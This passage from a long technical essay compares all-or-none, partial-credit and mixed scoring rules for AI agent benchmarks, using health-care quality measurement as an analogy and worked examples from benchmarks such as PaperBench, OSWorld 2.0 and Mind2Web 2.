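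Nolan and Berwick wrote in *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality—Reply*, their response to critics, that their main aim was to draw attention to the reliability of the whole system of care. If five treatments each reach 90% of patients and the failures are independent, only 59% of patients get all five, even though each figure looks respectable on its own. Nolan and Berwick argued that bundling measures makes flaws in the system easier to see and places more responsibility on the organisations that support doctors and nurses. Some clinicians had complained that they were already trying as hard as they could. Nolan and Berwick replied that "trying harder is not the answer" and that clinicians needed systems that made good care easier to deliver.

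Van Matre (2006), in *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality*, objected to all-or-none scoring with an example of three diabetes patients. Patient A receives all five elements of care, patient B receives almost all, and patient C receives none, yet B and C get the same score. Nolan and Berwick agreed that their measure would not help compare B with C, but said its purpose was to show the difference between A and B. A measure with different elements, such as access to affordable care, would be better for comparing B with C.

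All-or-none scores are still a poor guide to how bad the failures are. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) write that researchers use all-or-none scoring to measure excellent care, and weighted averages to place care on a continuum and identify poor performers. For AI agents, the choice of score similarly depends on whether a buyer wants to find work that needs no correction or to avoid agents that leave most of the work undone.

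Van Matre also worried that scores would eventually cluster near the top. Nolan and Berwick replied that this would be good, and that providers could then move on to new priorities.

Another critic, Chelmowski, pointed out that a patient whose yearly foot examination is one week late gets the same score as one whose examination is several years late. Nolan and Berwick answered that this information is lost in turning a length of time into a yes/no verdict, which can happen under any scoring rule. They recommended all-or-none measurement mainly for steps that are naturally yes or no, such as whether a doctor prescribed a needed drug. They are right about where the information is lost, but the scoring rule still affects how much the loss matters. If an examination is a week late, the patient's record loses credit for one of five elements under partial credit, but for all five under all-or-none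 measurement. A legal memo that gives a slightly wrong dollar amount could likewise lose credit for everything it got right.

Hayward (2007), in *All-or-Nothing Treatment Targets Make Bad Performance Measures*, made this criticism of two diabetes targets, one for blood sugar and one for blood pressure. Each was a single pass/fail threshold, so the argument is more about how to set a criterion than how to combine several. Hayward noted that risk often rises exponentially with distance from the ideal value, so small misses usually matter little. Yet a health plan could gain more by treating patients just above the 7% blood sugar target than by treating those at 8% or 9%, who stood to benefit more. Hayward feared this would lead to expensive and possibly harmful overtreatment of mild cases.

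Amundson, Isham and colleagues disagreed in *Who Should Receive Optimal Diabetes Care?* (2007), citing several years of experience in Minnesota. HealthPartners, a large health plan there, published comparisons of medical groups using an all-or-none measure that combined several treatment thresholds. This shows that such a measure can work for public reporting. Studies of surgery and sepsis bear more directly on whether it improves patients' health.

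The surgical study, published in *JAMA* in 2010, used records of 405,720 discharges from 398 US hospitals, according to The Hospitalist. Researchers examined six measures for preventing infection after surgery, individually and in all-or-none combinations. HospiMedica's *Mixed Results on the Effectiveness of Surgical Care Improvement Measures* reports that adherence to the broader combination was associated with a fall in infections from 14.2 to 6.8 per 1,000 discharges. Neither the individual measures nor a second combination was associated with a statistically significant reduction in risk.

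This pattern could appear because the preventive steps work best together, or because well-run hospitals are better both at completing every step and at preventing infections in other ways. Comparing the all-or-nothing score with individual measures also can't show that it predicts infections better than an average of the steps would.

The evidence on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is less favourable. US hospitals must report how often they complete a bundle of early treatments called SEP-1, and a patient's care fails the measure if any component is missing. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* covers 590 patients at several hospitals. Those whose care failed the measure tended to be older, have more other illnesses and be harder to diagnose. Passing SEP-1 appeared to reduce deaths, but the apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted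 for these differences. Some hospitals' high scores may therefore reflect easier cases, just as an agent's all-pass rate partly reflects the difficulty of its tasks.

SHEA's *New Recommendations to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (2023) records that the Infectious Diseases Society of America and several other societies recommended retiring the measure. Sepsis Alliance, an advocacy group, defends it as the only nationally standardised measure of whether patients get timely, evidence-based sepsis care.

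SEP-1 requires a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood, for every patient who meets the criteria for sepsis. In *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026) found that compliance fell at two hospitals when doctors ordered fewer cultures during a shortage of culture bottles in July 2024. They reviewed the cases without a culture and judged that doctors had safely avoided most of the cultures, with no demonstrable harm to patients. Each of those patients still counted as a complete failure under SEP-1 because one component was missing.

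## The case for partial credit

Supporters of partial credit object to all-or-nothing scoring of AI agents, the method SEP-1 uses for hospital care. They argue that a zero hides how far an agent got, where it went wrong and whether newer versions are improving.

The problem grows with the length of the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across email and a bank account. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. The original graded each task pass or fail, which the developers considered too coarse for the new tasks because an agent that made no real progress would score the same as one that did most of the work but missed a final verification step. The new version checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which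 work like the criteria in a rubric.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, make the same argument about tasks whose steps have a fixed order. Their tasks average 9.2 subgoals, and an agent has to complete each one before starting the next. An agent that gets stuck on the first subgoal and one that gets stuck on the ninth both fail to produce a finished file, so a check of the final file scores both zero. Counting completed subgoals shows where each agent stopped.

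### What a zero leaves out

A benchmark's two averages together show how much agents achieved on the tasks they failed. Suppose an agent has a criterion pass rate of p and an all-pass rate of a. Its fully passed tasks contribute a to the criterion pass rate, so the rest must come from the failed tasks:

average score on failed tasks = (p − a) / (1 − a)

On MYPCBENCH, Jang and colleagues also tested a smaller Qwen model, which had an all-pass rate of 2.7% and a criterion pass rate of 7.0%. The larger Qwen model's all-pass rate was only about five points higher, at 7.6%, but its criterion pass rate was 42.5%. It therefore averaged about 38% on the tasks it failed, compared with about 4% for the smaller model. The smaller model's criterion pass rate had been 20.2% before it could run typed commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard. A developer could learn from that drop that the extra tool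 was confusing the model, which would be hard to see in an all-pass rate so near zero.

Partial credit doesn't always show improvement more clearly, though. The table gives OSWorld 2.0 results for agents that took one action at a time.

| Model | All-pass rate | Average partial score | Average score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
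| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |

Sonnet completed only four more tasks than Kimi, but its partial score was nearly twice as high. Opus 4.8, by contrast, completed five more tasks than Opus 4.7 but had almost the same partial score. Partial credit is most useful where completions are rare. None of the models compared in *OSWorld 2.0* completed any of the longest tasks, which take people over 163 minutes, so an all-pass rate could not have separated the models on those tasks.

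The argument that partial credit shows where an agent failed also needs qualifying, because the individual verdicts show which criteria failed and their average doesn't. An all-or-nothing benchmark could publish those verdicts too.

Even the list may not explain why the agent failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 of them the checker had rejected acceptable work, and in seven the task itself was broken. Among the 122 genuine failures, poor planning and failure to check results were more common than errors such as clicking the wrong button. The reviewers identified these causes by going through the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots, and a partial score could not have replaced that review.

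### PaperBench's weighted tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early and detailed design for partial credit from OpenAI, asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, an agent had to write the code for the experiments and a script that ran them and reproduced the results. The rubrics contained 8,316 criteria in total, and each rubric took several weeks to write with one of the paper's original authors.

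Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole replication, which divides into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller requirements, and finally into yes/no criteria called leaves. The judge marks only the leaves. Every other part of the tree gets the weighted average of the parts directly below it. If those parts have scores s₁, …, sₖ and weights w₁, …, wₖ, then:

score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

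Suppose a replication has two branches, "methods" with weight 3 and "results" with weight 1. The methods branch has two equally weighted criteria, and the agent passes one of them, so that branch scores 1/2. The agent fails everything under results. The whole replication scores (3 × 1/2 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 37.5%.

The final score is still a weighted average of the criteria. A criterion's weight is the product of its shares at each level, so each methods criterion above has a weight of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The tree's advantage is that dividing a branch into more criteria doesn't increase the branch's weight. This matters in PaperBench because the rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 criteria, and in the longest one, 1,815 criteria check only whether particular experiments ran.

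PaperBench has three types of criteria. Code criteria cover whether the agent wrote a correct implementation, execution criteria whether it ran, and result criteria whether the output matches the paper. Starace and colleagues point out that result criteria alone would be enough to define a replication, but they added the other two so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

| Who attempted the papers | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
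|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Best of three human attempts, on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

These models are now old, but the table shows why the extra criteria seemed necessary. With result criteria alone, every model would have scored below 1%. People with advanced training in machine learning would have scored only 8.9% after 48 hours of work.

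The team also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code criteria. Later studies have used it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, took a small subset of its papers and kept the weighted tree. Scores on Code-Dev are a rough guide to scores on the full benchmark. With a harness that kept it working for the full time allowed, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full version, and Starace and colleagues found that its scores on the two correlated at only 0.48.

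### TheAgentCompany's bonus for finishing

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company where agents do 175 office tasks. The agents can use internal websites and message colleagues played by a language model. Each task has checkpoints worth different numbers of points, and the score combines these points with the all-or-nothing score A:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × A

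In one task, the agent has to manage a two-week programming schedule for a project called RisingWave. It earns two points for moving unfinished work to the next period and one for notifying the people responsible. It then downloads the project's code but fails to run a test on it, earning one point out of two. It never writes the report (two points) or revises it after feedback (one point). The agent earns four of the eight points but scores only 25%, because the formula halves the fraction of points earned and the agent doesn't get the bonus for finishing the task.

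Because of the bonus, an agent's score stays below 50% until it completes the task, then jumps to 100%. Xu and colleagues chose this formula to reward progress while giving agents a strong incentive to finish.

It also means their average isn't comparable with an ordinary criterion pass rate. The best model they report, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3% on average. Reversing the formula gives 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% as its average share of points. A reader who saw only the 39.3% might conclude that the agent earned little beyond its completed tasks, when it earned about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed.

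Several benchmarks in 2026 have reported the two averages separately. OSWorld 2.0 does this, and so does *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that explore new software environments, in its results on OSWorld 2.0's tasks. Separate figures let readers see whether a higher score came from more progress or from more finished tasks.

### Partial scores and overall verdicts in iOSWorld

If partial scores measure progress towards finishing a task, an agent that passes every criterion should have finished it. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether this holds. The team, which shares members with the MYPCBENCH team, built 26 iPhone apps containing the messages, payments and travel plans of one fictional user. The 133 tasks include finding a restaurant order, matching it to a bank charge and an emailed receipt, and noting any difference in price.

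The benchmark grades each run in two ways. For the main result, a model judge reviews the whole run and gives a single pass or fail. Each task also has a rubric of 4 to 13 criteria, averaging 8.4. The following results are for agents that received screenshots and a text description of the buttons and labels on the screen.

| Model | Overall pass rate | Average rubric score | Approximate rubric score on failed tasks |
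|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 81% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 10.5% | 29% | 21% |

These are the highest and lowest rubric scores among the six models. The last column uses the overall pass rate in place of the all-pass rate, which is the share of tasks with perfect rubrics. This makes little difference here, because the two rates differ by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, or at most about three tasks.

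That agreement partly supports both sides. It suggests that the rubrics cover roughly what the judge requires of a finished task, so a partial score measures progress toward a sensible end point. But it also suggests that the judge's standard for success was about as strict as all-or-nothing scoring. When Opus met 60% of the criteria on a task, the judge usually still marked the task as a failure. The two methods may also have passed different tasks despite their similar totals, since disagreements in opposite directions would cancel out.

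Jang and colleagues used the partial scores to help sort 422 failed runs by the five strongest models. In 51%, the agent used all 50 allowed steps. In another 23%, it stopped early after meeting at least two-thirds of the criteria, which the team called a premature stop. In the remaining 26%, it stopped early with a lower score, which they called giving up. On single-app tasks, 48% of failures were premature stops. A final check before stopping might fix many premature stops, but would probably do little for an agent that gave up near the beginning.

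### Scale Labs' criticism of strict checks

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) criticises two tasks in OSWorld 2.0 as too strict. The paper is from Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, which builds training tasks and automatic graders for agents.

In task 010 of OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to read emails, find an approval letter among several decoys, and compile a checklist covering ten files. Most tasks in the benchmark have many checkpoints, but the grader for this one makes a single comparison with a reference file. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scores 0 on this task and two weaker models score 1.

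This example concerns a single final check, so it isn't direct evidence about rubrics. A rubric would record what the leading model got right, and partial credit would reward it, but all-or-nothing scoring would still give the model 0 if it made one real mistake. A strong model can also fail a task that weaker ones pass even when the grader is working correctly. *OSWorld 2.0* describes task 010 as requiring an exact final state or format and penalising agents that don't check their work. Shi and colleagues don't describe the leading model's mistake, so their example shows how little we can learn from the zero, but not that the model deserved a better score.

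In task 018, the agent has to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that succeeds by a slightly different route, or whose answer differs a little in timing or format, gets the same zero as an agent that never tried. They add that such zeros give an agent little to learn from in training.

This criticism would apply to a full rubric under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose the task's rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, and the agent invites the right people and meets every other criterion except that it books the meeting five minutes late. The agent would score 0, compared with 88% under partial credit.

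Partial credit is only part of the solution. If five minutes makes no difference to anyone, the criterion is wrong and should accept a range of times, so that the agent gets full marks. OSWorld 2.0 reports a search for this kind of problem and the use of more flexible checks where agents would have lost credit for harmless formatting differences. But if the five minutes causes a clash with another meeting, 88% may be too generous.

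### Credit for easy criteria

The main objection to partial credit is that agents can collect points for things that hardly matter. In one of TheAgentCompany's tasks, the agent must collect project figures and post a summary for its colleagues. It gets one of the five points for opening the page that contains the figures. PaperBench has a similar problem on a larger scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% at replicating papers, but more than 18 of those 21 points came from writing code, and it reproduced almost none of the papers' results.

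Shi and colleagues criticize strict checks, but they also provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They found graders that gave scores above 80% to agents that submitted a blank template or returned the original file unchanged. They also took finished documents from 38 office tasks and changed the most important number in each. None of the 38 automatic graders failed the altered document. Twenty-five didn't detect the change, which is a fault in the checks themselves. The other 13 detected it, but averaging limited the loss to between 0.4% and 10.7% of the score.

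Designers can address some problems with partial credit by testing rubrics before using them. For OSWorld 2.0, reviewers checked that the checkpoints represented meaningful progress and looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. For example, a grader that checks only the stops on a route might reward driving directions when the user wanted the shortest walk. Designers can also grade a blank template to see how much credit an agent would get for doing nothing. If the template scores 80%, an agent that scores 90% has earned only half of the credit that required work.

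Another approach is to record which criteria depend on others. Starace and colleagues suggested this in 2025, and *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, does it. An agent that fails a criterion also fails every criterion that depends on it. For an expense claim, a designer could make "the claim has been submitted" depend on "the amount is correct", so that an agent would get no credit for submitting the wrong amount. Agents would still get credit for easy first steps, because those don't depend on anything else.

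TheAgentCompany's formula makes easy points worth less by halving all points on unfinished tasks, so opening the page earns 20% of the points but adds only 10% to the score. None of these methods would do much about the wrong number in an otherwise good document, since that number may be a single criterion that nothing else depends on. Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole document in that case, which amounts to making the number a critical criterion.

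These replies are most convincing if the score measures progress. PaperBench's code criteria are useful to a researcher who wants to know whether agents are getting closer to replicating papers, but someone who reads 21% as the share of results that an agent can reproduce would be mistaken.

### Choosing the weights

Giving important criteria more weight is the obvious way to limit credit for easy ones, but someone has to decide what is important. PaperBench weights each requirement by its importance to the paper, regardless of how hard it is. For TheAgentCompany, a person who hadn't written the task checked whether the points were reasonable and consistent with other tasks. These procedures can catch careless choices, but they can't establish that a three-point step is worth three times as much to an employer as a one-point step. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions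 of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

The choice of weights can change the order of two agents only when each passes a criterion that the other fails. If one agent passes everything the other passes and at least one more criterion, it scores higher under any set of positive weights.

In PaperBench's results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than o1 on code and worse on execution. If those were the only two types of criteria, and each model's score were a weighted average of its two figures in the table, o1 would overtake Claude only if execution had more than about 80% of the weight. Claude's lead is therefore fairly secure if writing correct code deserves a substantial share of the credit, though o1 would rank higher if all that mattered was whether the experiments run.

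Designers of all-or-nothing rubrics don't set numerical weights, but they make a similar choice when they decide which criteria to include. If they include a minor formatting criterion, an agent that fails it loses all credit for the task, while under partial credit that criterion could have a weight of 1%. Equal weights are also a choice, and how much each part of the work counts under them depends on how finely the author has divided it into criteria.

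Publishing separate scores for different types of criteria makes the choice less important. A reader of PaperBench can ignore the overall 21% and look at Claude's scores of 35.4% for code, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for results. Each figure still depends on weights within its own type, but nobody has to decide how much working code should compensate for a result that doesn't match the paper.

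## The case for mixed rules

A mixed rule makes some criteria decisive and allows partial credit on the others. For the dinner note in ShellBench, it could give no credit to a note that ignores a guest's allergy, but take off only a few points for one that leaves out a source file. Designers have built several versions, which differ mainly in how much of the score a critical failure cancels.

### Blocking checks and guardrails

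The simplest mixed rule adds gates to partial credit. If a task has k gates with verdicts g₁, …, gₖ, each 0 or 1, and P is its partial-credit score, then:

score = g₁ × … × gₖ × P

FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, uses a mixed rule. In each of its 132 tasks, an agent must change a real open-source program in a way the program's maintainers would accept. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a change scores 0 if it fails any blocking check or if the agent looked up the solution. Every other change gets a weighted score across the rubric.

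Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and the one blocking check is that existing features still work. The rest of the rubric gives 50% of the weight to good tests, 30% to documentation and 20% to readable code. A working fix with good tests and readable code but no documentation scores 70%. A fix that breaks an existing feature scores 0, even if the agent documented it well.

Artificial Analysis uses a similar rule in AutomationBench-AA, its version of a benchmark by the software company Zapier. The 657 tasks take place in simulated copies of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are already true and must stay true. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores 0 on the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completes.

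Suppose an agent has to send a renewal reminder to five customers without emailing two others who have opted out. The task has five objectives and two guardrails.

| What the agent does | Partial credit on all seven checks | AutomationBench-AA's rule | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the five customers and nobody else | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Emails four of the five and nobody else | 86% | 80% | 0 |
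| Emails all five and one who opted out | 86% | 0% | 0 |
| Does nothing | 29% | 0% | 0 |

Both simpler rules give the second and third rows the same score, even though a missing reminder is easy to send later and an unwanted one can't be taken back. The gate gives them different scores, and it gives an idle agent no points, because guardrails can only cancel points.

The average of gated scores is harder to interpret, because it combines two quantities:

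average score = share of tasks that clear the gates × average score on those tasks

An agent that never breaks a guardrail but completes 60% of the objectives on each task averages 60%, the same as an agent that completes every objective but breaks a guardrail on 40% of tasks. Most companies would much rather have the first agent, so a benchmark that gates scores on guardrails should also publish the share of tasks on which each agent breaks none.

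### Critical criteria inside a tree

A critical criterion can cancel the credit for one part of a task instead of the whole task. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) does this on 130 tasks that require long web searches. Its rubrics are trees, like PaperBench's, and average 50 nodes (the yes/no criteria plus the larger requirements they belong to). Each node is either critical or non-critical to the one above it.

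A node's score depends on the nodes directly below it:

score = 0, if any critical node below it scores less than 1

score = the mean of the non-critical nodes below it, if all the critical ones score 1

If all the nodes below are critical and all of them score 1, the score is 1.

In one task, the agent has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical to the whole task, so an agent that goes over it scores 0. The five pieces are non-critical, so each can earn credit separately, but every requirement for a piece is critical to that piece. If an agent stays within budget and finds three pieces that meet all their requirements and two that each miss one, it scores 3/5, or 60%.

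Mixed rules fit the idea of complements better than a single rule for the whole task. A wardrobe that is too wide for the room is useless whatever its colour, but it doesn't make a suitable desk any worse. Staying within budget earns no points of its own, so an agent that finds nothing gets no credit for meeting the budget.

The budget gate could still produce odd results if it adds up only the items the agent lists. An agent that finds one suitable chair and stops would then score 20%, while one that finds all five pieces and overspends by a few dollars would score 0.

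Some tasks also have steps that depend on earlier ones. If an agent has to find a research paper and then its first author's email address, it gets no credit for an address from the wrong paper.

*Mind2Web 2* reports two averages. "Partial Completion" is the average score for the whole tree, and "Success Rate" is the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1. A tree scores 1 only if every criterion passes, so the Success Rate is an all-pass rate. Changing which criteria are critical can therefore affect only Partial Completion.

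### PPT-EVAL's milder penalty

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) adapted these trees for 120 Microsoft PowerPoint tasks in *PPT-EVAL* and found the rule too harsh. Agents often met some but not all of a task's core requirements, and a single critical failure reduced their score to 0. The researchers wanted a score of 0 for no relevant progress, 1 for a perfect result, and roughly proportional scores in between.

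They kept the critical and non-critical labels but changed the formula. If C is the average score of the critical parts and N is the average score of the non-critical parts, then:

score = C − 0.3 × (1 − N), or 0 if that number is negative

Where all the parts are of the same type, the score is their plain average.

In one task, an agent had to add a fourth virtual processor, vCPU4, to a slide. It drew the circle but put it in the wrong place and did not update a related diagram. *Mind2Web 2*'s rule would give this 0. Suppose a simplified rubric has three critical criteria (the circle, its position and the diagram) and two non-critical ones (matching style and no unnecessary changes). The agent meets one critical criterion and both non-critical ones, so the new formula gives it 33%. If it had also changed an unrelated slide, N would be 1/2 and the score would fall to 18%. An agent that left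 the file untouched would score 0, since C would be 0. The formula therefore avoids the credit for blank templates that Shi and colleagues found.

The drawback is that failing a critical criterion no longer fails the whole task. On a rubric with ten critical criteria, a presentation that gets the company's revenue wrong and everything else right scores 90%. Gandhi and colleagues' rule is a form of partial credit with more weight on the core requirements. It suits a researcher measuring progress better than a manager deciding whether to present the slides.

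To test the rubrics, annotators made two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, aiming for different levels of completion. The order of the rubric scores largely matched the order of the intended levels, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the rubrics as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the new formula helped, because some of the agreement comes from the individual checks.

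The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 45% of tasks perfectly and had an average score of 57%. Human participants completed 80% perfectly and averaged 90%. On the tasks they did not complete perfectly, people therefore averaged about 50% and the agent about 22%.

### Interlock's separate verdict

*INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) measures progress and completion separately. It generates office tasks for training agents, with a median of 30 criteria per task, and gives each attempt both a partial score and a verdict of accepted or rejected.

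For the partial score, the rubric divides criteria into weighted groups. As in WebArena-Pro, failing a criterion also removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. Some criteria are essential to their group, and failing one sets the group's score to 0:

group score = share of the group's criteria that earn credit × product of its essential criteria

task score = weighted average of the group scores

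The calculation leaves out any required change that was already in place before the agent started, so an agent gets no credit for work it didn't need to do.

One task is to run a company's payroll. In one attempt, the agent held back an employee's net pay of $1,296.80 but did not record the gross cost of $1,760, which the accounts still required. Suppose a simplified rubric has two equally weighted groups, accounting and payments, with four criteria each. The agent fails only the criterion for the cost entry, but another accounting criterion, which requires the summary to agree with the entries, depends on it.

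| Rule | Accounting | Payments | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary partial credit | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| With the dependency | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| With the dependency, and the cost entry essential | 0% | 100% | 50% |

All three versions lead to the same verdict, because an attempt is accepted only if it passes every required criterion and reaches any separate quality threshold. Hao and colleagues trained their models only on accepted attempts.

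The separate verdict is useful because the partial score can stay high after a serious failure. Groups that the rubric marks as critical can carry at most half the total weight, so an agent could fail all of them and still score 50% or more. In another task, an agent's plan for a network of vehicle chargers met 41 of 44 criteria, or 93%. But the plan was incomplete because it supplied only 462 of the 612 kilowatt-hours that one source of demand needed.

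A second verdict doesn't help with errors that the grading misses altogether. Another attempt at the payroll task passed all 29 criteria even though it used a 19.5% tax rate where the rules required 22%.

### Near-pass rates and geometric means

Another compromise, the near-pass rate, doesn't require anyone to label criteria as critical. Unlike the all-pass rate, it counts a task as passed even if the agent misses a small number of criteria. Artificial Analysis reports two near-pass rates for its version of LAB, one allowing a single missed criterion and the other allowing two.

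The rubrics in this version have 44 to 90 criteria, with a median of 55. The table shows what near-pass rates would be for 55 criteria that fail independently.

| Criterion pass rate | No misses | At most one miss | At most two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3% | 15% | 35% |
| 97% | 19% | 51% | 77% |
| 99% | 58% | 89% | 98% |

An agent in the middle row has an unimpressive all-pass rate, but about three-quarters of its work needs at most two corrections. Astra for Law 6.2, the leading system on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, meets 94.4% of criteria and has an all-pass rate of 20.8%, even after a further check cancels credit for work with serious invented facts. If failures were independent, its all-pass rate on a 55-criterion rubric would be only 4%. Its failures must therefore be quite concentrated in certain tasks, and the table would be a poor guide to its near-pass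 rates.

Artificial Analysis counts missed criteria instead of using a percentage because rubrics differ in length. A 5% allowance would permit two misses on a rubric with 44 criteria and four on one with 90. But a fixed count is harder to meet on a longer rubric.

Near-pass rates also don't reflect how serious each miss is. In Harvey's Crestview task, every planted legal issue has at least four criteria, so a memo that completely omits an issue can't be a near-pass. But a memo with the wrong total financial exposure might fail only one criterion, and it would then count as a near-pass, just like a memo with a minor formatting mistake.

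A geometric mean penalises a serious weakness without setting a cut-off. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make long videos, scores each video from 0 to 1 on how well it follows the request (specification), stays consistent and looks plausible. It multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root:

score = (specification × consistency × plausibility)^(1/3)

A video with three scores of 0.6 has a geometric mean of 0.6. One with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05 has the same ordinary average, but its geometric mean is only 0.335.

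This works because the three scores can take intermediate values. If they were yes/no verdicts, a single failure would make the product 0, and the geometric mean would be the same as all-or-nothing scoring. (*VAHBench* replaces very low scores with a small positive number, so its result never reaches 0.) A rubric designer with yes/no criteria could still calculate the share passed in each group of criteria, then combine those shares with a geometric mean.

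### Who decides what is critical

Mixed rules leave much of the original dispute for whoever writes the rubric to settle. Lawyers who disagree about whether one wrong dollar amount ruins a memo will also disagree about whether getting that amount right should be a critical criterion.

Labelling a criterion critical can decide which agent wins. Suppose agent C meets nine of ten criteria on a task but gets the total liability wrong, while agent D gets the liability right but meets only seven criteria. Under partial credit, C leads by 90% to 70%. If the liability criterion becomes a gate that earns no points, C scores 0 and D scores 6/9, or 67%. With ten criteria, there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones are critical, and an author who has already seen the results could choose one that favours a particular agent.

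Numerical penalties give authors another setting to adjust. Under Gandhi and colleagues' formula, a presentation that meets every critical criterion and no others scores 70%, more than one that meets 60% of the critical criteria and all the others. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the first presentation would score 50%, less than the second.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of whether models produce harmful content. If the law requires an evaluation but doesn't specify what counts as valid evidence, developers can choose the scorer, the thresholds and the results they report. The paper recommends publishing the rule for combining scores, along with how much the results change under other reasonable scoring methods.

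Readers also need to know which rule produced a score. Hao and colleagues ran AutomationBench's public tasks under a stricter rule than AutomationBench-AA's, passing an agent only if it met every required check. One of their untrained models passed 14.3% of tasks, but that result is little help in predicting its score with partial credit and guardrails. Artificial Analysis launched its version of LAB with a plain all-pass rate. It later added the check for invented facts, introduced new judges and revised tasks, so the old and new scores aren't comparable.

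The simpler rules also involve deciding which criteria are critical, though. All-or-nothing scoring treats every criterion as critical, and partial credit treats none of them that way. Either can be harder to defend than a considered list. It is more useful to ask whether the labels have some basis other than the author's opinion.

In AutomationBench-AA, whether a check is a guardrail depends on whether it is true before the agent starts. This rule leaves little room for tuning, but it also means that changing a harmless field in a spreadsheet could be penalized as heavily as emailing a customer who opted out. By contrast, Cognition built FrontierCode with open-source maintainers, who regularly decide which faults are bad enough to reject a change.

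Designers can also fix the labels before testing any agents and publish the all-pass rate and criterion pass rate, neither of which depends on the labels, alongside the mixed score. On a simple rubric with equal weights, making every criterion a gate gives the all-or-nothing score, making none a gate gives the partial-credit score, and any other choice gives a score between the two. The gap between the two averages therefore shows how much the choice of gates could change the mixed score.

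*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) similarly recommends that benchmarks produce diagnostic results "rather than only an aggregate mean". The paper classifies rubrics separately by what part of the work they examine, how they check it, how the verdicts count towards the score, and where the criteria come from. Keeping the scoring rule separate from the checks makes it easier to calculate several scores from the same verdicts. Artificial Analysis does this for GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on long professional documents, reporting an all-pass rate as the main result and a criterion pass rate as the secondary one.

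Steunebrink also recommends piloting the judge against human graders and grading control submissions. Documents with one important number changed, like those Shi and colleagues altered, would make good controls for a mixed rule. If such a document still scores 90%, either the judge missed the error or the rubric's author didn't make that number critical.

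## Whether the criteria are necessary, complete and correctly graded

An all-pass rate measures the share of usable work only if every criterion is necessary, the rubric covers everything important, and the judge's verdicts are correct. The rate will be too low if usable work fails an unnecessary criterion, and too high if the rubric omits a necessary one. Judging mistakes can shift it either way. These errors can cancel out, so a flawed rubric can still produce a believable average.

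### The source files in the dinner task

One criterion decides most of the results in ShellBench's dinner task. Of 846 attempts, 220 passed all nine criteria and 518 failed only because the note didn't name all the required source files. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

The request asks for a concise note that includes "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". The rubric requires the agent to identify all five of these sources, each by file name, title or email subject line: the group's chat, a travel calendar, a spreadsheet of past restaurant bills, the booking confirmation and a list of vouchers. In an example from Koc and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two.

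There is a good case for grading this strictly. The workspace has 180 files, and some are out of date, including an expired voucher for another restaurant. Knowing which files the agent relied on lets the user check the budget in a minute or two, when they might otherwise have to search the workspace. The user also explicitly asked for the files, and someone who gave a colleague the same instruction could reasonably send back a note that left them out.

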